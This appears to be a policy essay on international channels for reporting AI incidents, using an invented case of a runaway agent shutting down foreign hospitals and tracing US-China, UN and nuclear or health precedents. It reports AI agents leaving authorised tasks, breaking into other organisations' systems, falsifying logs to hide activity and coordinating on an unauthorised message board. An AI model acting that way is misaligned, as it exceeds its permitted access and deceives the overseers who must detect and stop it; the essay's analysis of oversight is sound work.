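# International channels for AI incidents and disputes, and how they can be protected from use as leverage

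## What an AI incident channel is for

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. When the harm crosses a border, two governments have to discuss it, often urgently. An incident channel is an arrangement, set up in advance, for governments to tell each other about AI incidents and ask questions about them. It can be a telephone line, a secure message link between two offices or a duty desk at an international body.

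In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that the European Union's AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development both limit the term "AI incident" to cases where harm has already happened, while some public databases also count near misses. The wider definition makes more sense for a channel whose first use is to warn.

The model for an AI incident channel is the Cold War hotline. Before it existed, Soviet diplomats in Washington gave urgent telegrams to a messenger, and their ambassador later recalled praying that the man would not stop on the way to chat with some girl. Ruhl (2024) retells this story in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* to argue for an AI version. Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct link in 1963 and then used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's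 at stake*. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which should allow either side to warn the other promptly, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

It is hard to know how much the old hotlines helped because, as Ruhl concedes, most of the messages are still secret and nobody can rerun history without the hotlines. The comparison also fails in an important way, because each leader in 1963 knew who controlled his own missiles, while a government today may not know what a company on its territory has released into someone else's network.

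### The hospital example

In this invented case, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own with access to tools and networks) leaves its authorised task at 02:00 and disables imaging and scheduling in State B's hospitals. A developer (a company or laboratory that builds or runs AI systems) in State A runs the agent. B's network defenders see the traffic coming from A, and B's cabinet will decide at 08:00 whether to retaliate. State C is friendly with both.

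The case is close to what specialists expect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the American broadcaster VOA that Washington and Beijing would probably concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage. His example was a hospital forced to close by a cyberattack that an AI system had carried out by accident.

At 02:00 B knows little beyond where the traffic comes from. A's government may have ordered an attack, a criminal may have rented machines in A, or a third state may be using A's network as cover. In fact, a program has escaped its operators' control, but B has no way to tell. These possibilities call for conflicting responses. B may want to answer an attack by A's government fast enough to deter a second one. But if the cause is a runaway agent, B needs people in A to switch it off, and a strike on A's networks would hit those people. When OpenAI's agents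 broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face learned who was responsible only because OpenAI came forward, as Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* recounts.

Exercises with officials and experts run into the same problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack hit the country and nobody could say who was behind it. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. In the second turn, about a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were the cause. The designers scripted that week, so it doesn't measure how long an investigation takes. A two-hour exercise also can't show what a real cabinet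 would do, but this one does show that the decision depends on who or what is thought to be responsible, and B's cabinet has six hours to make it.

A later set of exercises points to a second problem, that officials may depend on the developer for facts. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how senior German, Dutch and French officials handled a simulated crisis in which criminals exploited a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The officials spent time debating what they were facing, had to rely on what the developer chose to share, and found international negotiation too slow once the crisis had begun. They could at least reach the developer, because their own state had funded it in the scenario, whereas B's officials would have to ask a foreign company for help at night, through a foreign government.

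That foreign government may know nothing either. Under the EU's rules, as Sidhu and colleagues set them out, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days after a death and fifteen days otherwise. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If A had copied either set of rules, the developer could meet every deadline and A's government could still know nothing at 08:00. Nuclear rules are stricter. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) reports that American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, and proposes telephone lines staffed around the clock for AI emergencies too. Even under the nuclear rules, only the shortest deadlines would help B.

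### Four functions under one name

An AI incident channel can be used to warn the other side, clarify what is happening, settle the dispute that follows, and learn from past incidents. People who call for a "hotline" tend to have several of these jobs in mind at once. One office could in principle do all four, but they need different people, and they differ even more in how fast they must be done and who may listen.

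A warning takes a single message, formally called a notification, in which one government tells another, or an international body, that an incident has happened or may happen. In the hospital example, A would ideally send a notification within minutes, saying that an agent has escaped, which addresses to block, and that the developer is shutting the agent down. To do that, A needs a contact point, a named office or official that sends and receives such messages, with someone always on duty who is allowed to send one before a minister has approved the wording. A first warning can contain little detail, and so give away few secrets, but it must not be late. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh point out in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the telephone link between the American and Chinese defence establishments requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

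Clarifying starts when B writes back to ask whether the agent is still running, whether anyone can stop it, and whether it copied patient records. These questions are beyond the duty officer. B needs an engineer who can read the agent's logs and an official who can answer for the state, and these are seldom the same person. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both Washington and Beijing, the people who know how to test advanced models often lack authority, while those with authority cannot judge the models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, therefore want delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts. They are writing about scheduled talks, but their advice applies even more strongly to an emergency in the middle of the night. Clarifying also requires more secrecy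 than warning, because A's answers may reveal how the developer's safeguards failed and B's questions may reveal which hospital systems are weak.

Suppose that B accepts the explanation and does not retaliate. The hospitals still have costs, and perhaps patients have died. Lawyers and foreign ministries will need months or years to settle that dispute. The negotiators will want privacy while they try out offers, but B's public will expect to see the result. At this stage the parties usually turn to a mediator, a third party that helps them reach a settlement but cannot impose one. State C could be that mediator. It could also help in a more limited way much earlier, by carrying messages between A and B without proposing any terms if the two are not on speaking terms that night. Diplomats call this good offices, the lightest form of third-party help.

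Learning is the slowest of the four and gains most from openness, since one developer's agent may fail in the same way as another's. International civil aviation standards require investigators to look into near misses under a well-tried no-blame principle, which *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites as a precedent for AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that workshop participants thought sharing incidents might need a body with many member states, and compared it with the computer emergency response teams used in cybersecurity. But the no-blame principle is hard to combine with settling claims. If an engineer admits to safety investigators that her team had switched off a monitor, and the same office is negotiating compensation, she gives B's lawyers evidence for their claim and will keep quiet next time.

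The AI industry already draws part of this distinction. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI developers, separates information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and rests on mutual agreement, while a specific event triggers reporting, which goes only from the company to an authority. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, uses the same scheme and gives collective learning and prevention as the purpose of sharing. Sharing and reporting roughly correspond to learning and warning. Clarifying and settling are less prominent because, unlike A and B, a company that reports to its own government faces a regulator who can demand more documents and order a remedy.

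Proposals for a channel between Washington and Beijing also leave out dispute settlement. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that the channel develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, establish notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Elmgren and Koh would limit their channel to factual, technical information and exclude arguments about who is to blame. A narrow channel offends fewer people and probably lasts longer, but B's cabinet wants to know exactly who was responsible. A technical channel can supply the developer's name and the time of the shutdown, and B must then draw its own conclusion.

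### Three kinds of event

The incidents a channel handles vary as much as its purposes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that incidents fall into two groups: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, prefers a grouping from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and systemic risks. Splitting malfunctions by when they occur is useful for a channel, because the timing determines who has the facts.

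An accident during development or testing happens while the developer is running its own system. The developer should have full logs and can stop the run, but may be reluctant to tell anyone. Unintended behaviour in use occurs after a customer has started using the system. The developer then holds some of the records, and the customer or a cloud provider holds the rest. Sidhu and colleagues note that those who monitor a system may not have access to the text users enter. A's government might have to question several companies before it could answer B. In a deliberate attack, someone uses AI to cause harm.

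To B, these look much the same in the first hours. Even concealment does little to distinguish them. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents in the Hugging Face case falsified logs to hide their activity, but the break-in grew out of a safety exercise. Gomez and colleagues offer eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination, the first of which is whether AI was a cause. When they tried the criteria on ten incidents, the results were reliable for sudden, severe events in which AI's part was identifiable. The hospital case is sudden and severe, but B cannot confidently identify AI's part until somebody in A opens the logs.

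Deliberate attacks are the hardest incidents to discuss honestly. State A's officials will call the incident an accident whether the AI agent escaped or A's intelligence service sent it, so state B learns almost nothing from their statement alone. B is also unlikely to be candid, because a convincing accusation would have to show how B knows, and that may make an intelligence source unusable when B needs it again.

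The operator and the model may also come from different countries. State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* recounts how the American developer Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that its model had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a Chinese state-sponsored cyber campaign. Technical attribution identifies the system and the operator that caused an event, in this case an American system and a Chinese operator. The rules of legal attribution determine whether the event counts as an act of the Chinese state. A government can be right about the technical attribution and still face a long argument about the legal attribution.

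Elmgren and Koh propose reserving the channel for risks that both sides share, such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors, and sending clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents elsewhere. This is a sensible agenda for regular meetings, but it is close to circular during an incident, because B opens the channel to find out which kind of event has occurred.

### Dependence and leverage

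Leverage is the power to obtain a concession by threatening to withhold, distort or exploit something the other side needs, which here is the channel itself. At 03:00 B needs A to find the developer and have the agent stopped. A's government could hint that help would come faster if B dropped a complaint about tariffs. This is linkage, which means making the use of a channel depend on concessions in another matter. MacCarthy and Schonander advise keeping export controls out of the US-China talks, which would remove one obvious subject for linkage if both sides followed the advice.

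The most that A can extract from B by withholding an answer is roughly what B would lose without it, minus whatever B could find out by other means. A good channel raises this amount because B comes to rely on it. Suppose that A has answered quickly and truthfully for five years. B's cabinet now waits for A's call, and B has let its own capacity to investigate foreign AI agents run down, which seemed a reasonable saving at the time. The more B depends on the channel, the more A can demand for keeping it open. B could avoid this danger by not relying on the channel at all, but then the channel would be useless.

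Nobody has yet bargained over an AI channel during a crisis, so the risk that someone will is inferred. But some people on both sides are already wary. Elmgren and Koh say a key American concern is that China may demand concessions for taking part, as they believe it has done with earlier bilateral mechanisms. In China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China, wants incident reporting to be reciprocal and rejects any framework that the United States alone defines.

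Elmgren and Koh consider the strongest safeguard to be that both governments see roughly the same risk, because if each expects to benefit from the channel, neither has a reason to use it as leverage. Shared risk may well get a channel built, but it helps less after an incident, when one country needs the channel more than the other. Suppose an AI agent from country A has shut down hospitals in country B, while A's own hospitals still work. The prospect that their positions may be reversed next time is what restrains A from exploiting B's need. It should have some effect if the two countries have comparable AI industries, but very little if B has no developers whose agents could ever hurt A.

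The problem remains if A and B refuse to speak to each other and State C carries every message, because both then depend on C, which has its own trade deals and alliances to consider.

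## Who is connected to whom: two-state lines, networks and central hubs

The layout of a channel partly determines how far B depends on A or on State C. A two-state line joins only two governments. In a network, each state names a contact point, every member gets the list, and members call one another directly. A hub is an office, usually inside an international body, that receives messages from all members and passes them on. For AI, governments have so far agreed on only one two-state line, between the United States and China. A network exists for cyber incidents in general, but there are only proposals for an AI hub.

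### Counting the links

Connecting every pair of n states by a separate line takes n(n − 1)/2 lines, because each state has n − 1 possible partners and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. A hub needs only n links. Ten states would need 45 lines or 10 links, and the 193 members of the United Nations would need 18,528 lines or 193 links. A 194th member would need 193 new lines or one new link. A network is as easy to maintain as a hub, because each state looks after a single entry in the list, but its members still have to deal with one another pair by pair.

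The figure of 18,528 overstates the number of lines needed for AI, because two countries without developers of powerful agents have little to warn each other about. If only k of the n states have such developers, the number of pairs that matter is k(k − 1)/2 + k(n − k). The first term counts pairs of developer states, and the second counts pairs of a developer state and a non-developer state. Two developer states among 193 would need 383 lines, and five would need 950. The count rises if agents run on rented machines in other countries, or if people download powerful models and run them at home. Even with 383 lines, each of the two developer states would have to be ready to answer 192 partners at any hour.

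| | Two-state lines | Network of contact points | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 states need | 45 lines | 10 entries in a list | 10 links |
| 193 states need | 18,528 lines | 193 entries in a list | 193 links |
| Who can block a message | Either government | The government that receives it | The hub's staff, its host country, or the members who control its rules and budget |
| Where delay comes from | An empty desk, or a reply that needs a minister's approval | Old telephone numbers, and contacts who have never spoken before | The extra step through the hub, especially if its staff check a message before passing it on |
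| How capture happens | The side with more to offer sets the terms | A group of members rewrites the common rules | A powerful member influences which incidents the hub reports and in what words |

The main worries about hubs are capture, in which one party gains control of a shared arrangement and runs it for its own benefit, and the damage a breakdown would do. If a hub stopped working, every pair of states that relied on it would lose contact at once, whereas cutting a two-state line affects only one pair.

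A hub has one advantage for the weaker state. On a two-state line, the stronger state can ignore a question without anyone else knowing. If the question goes through a hub, the staff there can see that it has not been answered, and so can other members if the rules allow it. This should make the stronger state a little more careful, but only if it cares what the others think.

### The line between Washington and Beijing

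Researchers were proposing AI hotlines years before any government agreed to one. In early 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held the workshop discussed earlier on confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals take to avoid misreading each other. The workshop's list of measures included crisis hotlines. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety series and issued a statement asking national AI safety authorities to agree on incident reporting and contingency plans, but neither group could commit a government to anything.

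American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks that led to the incident channel began with Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Sources in his administration had told Reuters that the two countries needed communication channels to avoid accidental conflict, according to a Fudan University account that month. During the visit, however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the two leaders had agreed on government talks about AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 19 May.

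Bessent pressed for the incident channel when he met Chinese officials on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). He proposed that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about serious incidents involving its own models (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). That covers A's duty to warn B in the hospital example, but it does not obviously cover the more likely case, in which B notices the damage first and wants to ask A about it.

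Late on Friday 25 September, the White House released a fact sheet with two AI items. The first was a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the second was a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, which was to meet next by November. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, which the White House said both sides had agreed to use. For a few hours before the release, it had looked as if the leaders had not taken up the idea of a line. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) had described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced the line beforehand.

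The Chinese foreign ministry's text has the same two items under different names, a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a China-US AI Dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. One of the two governments reported a deal on vocabulary that the other did not follow in its own text. The difference is probably harmless, since both sides know what they are talking about. But "super intelligence" ordinarily means a machine that far surpasses people, and the program that shut down B's hospitals may not be one. An official who wanted to avoid answering could say that the event fell outside the channel.

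Alongside the channel, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If that work produces a second line, an incident involving a military AI system could be handled through either, and each government will have to decide which to use.

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account so far in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the Shenzhen meeting later that month would advance the new dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. He said they had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents,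 and he warned the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. The Chinese state news agency's report that evening, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentioned the dialogue on artificial intelligence but not the alert channel. Shi and Liu wrote that the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue, six months after Trump's visit to Beijing.

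Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. In Xinhua's English readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. In the fuller Chinese readout, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (2026), Xi speaks of artificial intelligence, while Trump wants more cooperation in farm products, energy and superintelligence. Neither readout mentions the incident channel or the Dialogue. Washington had not published its own readout by the day after the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

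Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found that this understanding appeared in no written statement from the talks. It would be an important principle if both sides hold to it, but it doesn't set up a channel for them to contact each other.

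### What the two governments have left open

The September texts included a promise to hold an exchange in November. The two leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and both governments could call that conversation the exchange. But by late November neither had publicly reported a session of the Dialogue with named delegations and an agenda. Trade arrangements also moved more slowly than announced. The White House said in September that a new Board of Trade had begun operating that week, while the Chinese commerce ministry dated the board's inaugural meeting to 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A seven-week gap between announcement and first meeting may be normal for these two governments. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their officials now have to draft an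 action plan for the whole relationship, which could include the channel.

At least three things need an answer before anyone could use the line in an emergency.

The first gap, as Berkowitz pointed out in September, was that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to trigger an alert or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked the news agency AFP whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. These would go to different ministries, and a government with something to hide would choose the narrowest definition. Nobody has settled the contact points either. Bessent is the lead American official for relations with China, and his counterpart in creating the dialogue was Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Both men also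 handle economic disputes, including the one over chips, which makes it easier to trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. Neither will be available every night, whereas the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow have permanent staff for their messages. Finally, no public text sets a time to reply or even requires a reply. EconoTimes also pointed out that nothing public specifies what happens after an alert.

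Suppose A and B in the hospital example had exactly this agreement. At 02:30 B's officials would know that a channel existed, but not which office to contact, whether the agreement covered hospital scheduling, or whether silence at 05:00 meant that A was investigating or that nobody had read the message. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called an AI hotline a step in the right direction but found it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Several of these gaps are easy to fill. The two governments could exchange duty-desk numbers in an afternoon, but they had not announced doing so by late November. This is modest evidence that the political signal mattered more to them than a working line, though they may have exchanged numbers privately.

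The line also joins only two countries. On 23 September, two days before the White House fact sheet, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an account from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Australia is a close American ally and has many ways to reach Washington. A country with weaker ties would have had to start by calling an embassy.

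### The UN's directory of cyber contacts

States already have a worldwide network they could use for AI incidents, though it was designed for cyberattacks. In July 2023, a UN working group on the security of information technology agreed on the design of a Global Points of Contact Directory, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs opened in May 2024. The office maintains the list of contacts, but states communicate with each other directly rather than through the office.

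Joining is voluntary, and a state can name two kinds of contact. The diplomatic contact, normally someone in the foreign ministry, can speak for the government. The technical contact, who can read logs and get traffic blocked, usually works in the national computer emergency response team, which handles attacks on a country's networks. This pairing addresses the split between expertise and authority that Asia Society found in Washington and Beijing, but only if the two contacts in each capital know each other.

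The UN office regularly sends the contacts a test message and asks them to confirm receipt. These tests are probably the most useful thing about the directory, because they reveal dead mailboxes and retired officials before an emergency. The office has also drafted an optional template that states can fill in when they ask for information or help. A recipient who knows the template can quickly see what the sender wants, which matters most when the two have never spoken and do not share a language.

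More than 110 states, well over half of the UN's members, had joined the network by early 2025. But a call needs a contact at both ends, and 110 states form only 5,995 possible pairs, about a third of the 18,528 pairs in the whole UN. A few missing members therefore leave many more pairs of states unconnected, and the missing states tend to be ones that some other state wants to reach.

In the hospital example, the directory would help B to some extent. An agent breaking into hospital systems is a cyber incident, so B's response team could write to its counterpart in A at 02:30 without first deciding whether AI was the cause. A's team could then start looking for the machines the traffic came from. But these teams deal with networks, and A's team may not know which developer runs the agent or whom to contact there. A government could give its own technical contact that information in advance,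 without asking anyone's permission. The directory is poorly suited to other AI incidents. If a model had given somebody working instructions for a pathogen, the right people to call would be in a health ministry.

State A cannot block state B's message in this layout because the message goes directly to A's contact, but that contact can leave it unanswered. The rules set no deadline for a substantive reply. Delay comes mostly from unfamiliarity. Capture is harder than with a hub because the UN office has little discretion, but states can obstruct changes to the rules. When the working group's mandate ended in 2025, members agreed to continue its work in a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which now manages the directory and decides by consensus. Any state could therefore stop a proposal to add a separate AI contact or a deadline for replies. The consensus rule also protects members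 from a majority that might want to use the directory against them.

Exchanges between contacts are private, so outsiders can judge the directory by its design and tests, but hardly at all by how it has been used in a crisis.

### Proposals for a hub

In September 2026 several people asked the United Nations for a more centralised arrangement. On 23 September France, as president of the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it spreads expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses in cyber, biology and chemistry. Four of the guests spoke about incidents, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports their requests.

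Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share information about new vulnerabilities and threats. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did.

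These requests overlap less than they seem to. Bengio's shared mechanism would mainly help people learn from incidents, since a common definition lets them compare cases. Amodei's system is for giving warnings. To clarify what had happened, B's engineers would need the traces Delangue asks for, which a developer would be most reluctant to hand over. Altman's channels include hospitals and power companies as well as governments, so they are closer to a network than to a hub. One institution could try to do all this, but it would then face the conflict between openness and secrecy internally.

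Two of the four people who asked for this run companies whose agents have broken into other organisations' systems, and a single international reporting system may suit them better than fifty national ones. This does not make them wrong, but it suggests that governments should expect the companies to have views on how much a report must contain.

Two days earlier, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway had launched A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. It asks governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", and asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms while they explore a new international institution. According to Asianet Newsable (2026), the institution would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The published list of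 endorsers included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the president of the European Commission, but not the United States or China.

The trigger in that last phrase is a capability, such as a model becoming able to help build a weapon. Capabilities can emerge months before anyone is harmed, so a body that meets at that point would be useful for prevention. But B needs an office that is open at 02:00, and the Call doesn't describe one. A defender of the Call could reply that shared reporting comes first and the details later, and that existing mechanisms might provide the office.

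The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the Call and has since gone further. At the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to establish independent, credible oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he argued that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another and save them from facing the same dangers alone. His term is nearly over, so a successor will have to hold governments to the deadline. The summit's formal product, the Bridgetown Call to Action, focused on investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. This matters for incidents because a government without engineers may not know how to act on a warning from a hub.

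The UN already has one piece of a hub for learning. In September its scientific panel published a brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face, describing how the agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The brief reached governments about two months after the break-in, which is quick for a scientific body but too late for a cabinet that has to decide within hours.

### Washington's refusal and Beijing's alternative

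The American government has repeatedly and publicly rejected the larger plans. Trump told the General Assembly that his country would have no part in a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the Security Council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting international dialogue on AI drift towards global governance. Trump's stated reasons are that he wants to keep the American lead and believes global rules would destroy the technology's potential, which he calls "almost completely good". He concedes that it has some bad elements and that people have to watch it.

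A third reason is that the proposed institutions, which would set standards and verify compliance, would give other countries a say over American companies. Since those companies build many of the strongest models, the United States would give up more than most members. A line to Beijing requires it to give up far less, because it commits Washington to only one partner and leaves companies' product decisions alone. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, but that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

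China takes the opposite position, as the Center on International Cooperation observed of the Council meeting. Beijing has said since 2023 that it supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. His stated reason was that AI might otherwise become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and that developing countries need access to the technology and a voice in the rules. Many governments share that concern. China would also gain from these arrangements. It can expect more support in a body where every state has a vote than in a club of American allies, and an organisation's host usually has some influence over its staff and agenda. This influence is the risk of capture listed in the table, and states could raise the same concern about New York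 as about Shanghai.

A hub can work without most countries, but hardly without those where the developers are. Suppose A stays out because of the dispute. B can still report the attack to the hub, and the staff can warn hospitals elsewhere to block the same addresses. That warning is useful, but nobody at the hub can tell B whether the agent is still running, because the logs are in A.

A hub that only passed on warnings might avoid part of the American objection, because it would not need the power to set standards. The Call for Control combines incident reporting with verification, perhaps because a hub that could not check messages would pass on false ones too. It is unknown whether Washington would accept a hub with no other powers, but its stated fear of drift suggests that it would want firm limits written in from the start.

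## What must be reported, and how it gets from a company to a government

Any agreement to warn other countries has to define which events call for a warning, a definition lawyers call the trigger. If the trigger is too narrow, A can keep quiet about a dangerous event without breaking the agreement, and if it is too wide, B's duty desk gets so many notifications that its staff stop reading them carefully. The older agreements on nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks define their triggers in three ways: by the event's effect in another country, by a short test, or by a list of events.

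### Effects across a border

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant more than a thousand kilometres away detected the fallout. The Soviet government acknowledged an accident only that evening, in a statement of a few sentences, after Swedish diplomats had started asking questions. Five months after the explosion, governments meeting in Vienna adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It entered into force a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

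The duty to notify depends mainly on an accident's effects abroad. It applies when an accident involving a listed kind of facility or activity, such as a reactor or a shipment of nuclear fuel, has released radioactive material or is likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, and could affect safety in another state. The convention covers accidents involving the government's own facilities and activities as well as those of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control". An AI agreement would need the same words, because private companies run most of the powerful agents.

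A state in this position must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries that may be affected of the accident's nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then promptly send fuller details, including the assumed cause, the expected course of the accident and the protective measures taken. It only has to report what it knows at the time, but must add to this at intervals. This two-step duty would suit AI well, because A could send its first warning long before anyone understood why the agent had left its task.

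The convention relies heavily on the honesty of the notifying state. It requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and the state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether the effects could be significant in other states. The list of facilities and activities covered by this duty omits nuclear weapons, so an accident with a warhead falls under a separate article that makes notification voluntary. Governments would probably want the same exception for AI agents run by their armed forces and intelligence services, and B would then have no right to a warning about the agents it fears most.

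An effect trigger is also harder to apply to AI. A reactor's operators can measure a release at its source and use weather forecasts to predict where it will go. State A's developer can see in its logs which machines the agent has reached, but it may not be able to tell that those machines schedule surgery in a hospital. If A doesn't have to report until it is sure of the harm in B, the report will come too late, so the words "may result" in the nuclear text are worth copying.

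### The two-out-of-four test

The WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, the World Health Organization's binding rules on outbreaks, give officials a more definite procedure. Annex 2 contains four questions about an event:

1. Is its impact on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

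If the answer to any two questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO. If not, officials repeat the assessment when they know more. Under the regulations, officials who have too little information to finish the assessment should still keep the WHO informed and consult it.

The questions need only small changes for AI. "Public health" becomes harm to people or essential services, "spread" becomes harm in other countries, and the last question can ask about retaliation as well as restrictions. Suppose that at 02:30 an engineer in State A sees that an agent has left its task and is inside a hospital's network in State B. She does not know whether any patient has been harmed, but an agent breaking into a hospital on its own initiative is unusual, and the event is already international. Two yes answers are enough to require A to notify. By 08:00, with the hospital's imaging down and B's cabinet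 discussing a strike, all four answers would be yes. The test is especially useful because A doesn't have to establish how bad the damage is before it sends a warning.

The answer to the second question will change as incidents become familiar, though. An AI agent breaking into a foreign system was extraordinary in June 2026 but may be a common nuisance by 2028. Officials would then answer no, and an intrusion that had done little visible harm would score only one yes, for crossing a border. Whoever maintains such a test would have to decide whether familiar events must still be reported. Exempting them seems reasonable for diseases, since doctors know what to do about the common ones, but less so for runaway agents if nobody has learned to stop them.

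Timing is a bigger difficulty. A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event, but Article 6, which contains this duty, doesn't limit how long the assessment may take. In the proposed amendments compiled by WHO (2023), Russia, Malaysia, India, New Zealand and the United States all wanted to add a 48-hour limit to Article 6, but the version that governments adopted in 2024 leaves it out. A separate annex requires states to be capable of assessing urgent reports within 48 hours, which is weaker than a duty to do so in each case. In an AI version, the deadline should run from when officials first receive evidence, because otherwise A could spend days on its four questions and still meet it.

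### Lists, and the OECD's two labels

The health regulations also list diseases that a state must notify without going through the questions: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. A single case is enough. For a case of a disease on a second list, such as cholera or plague, officials must go through the questions.

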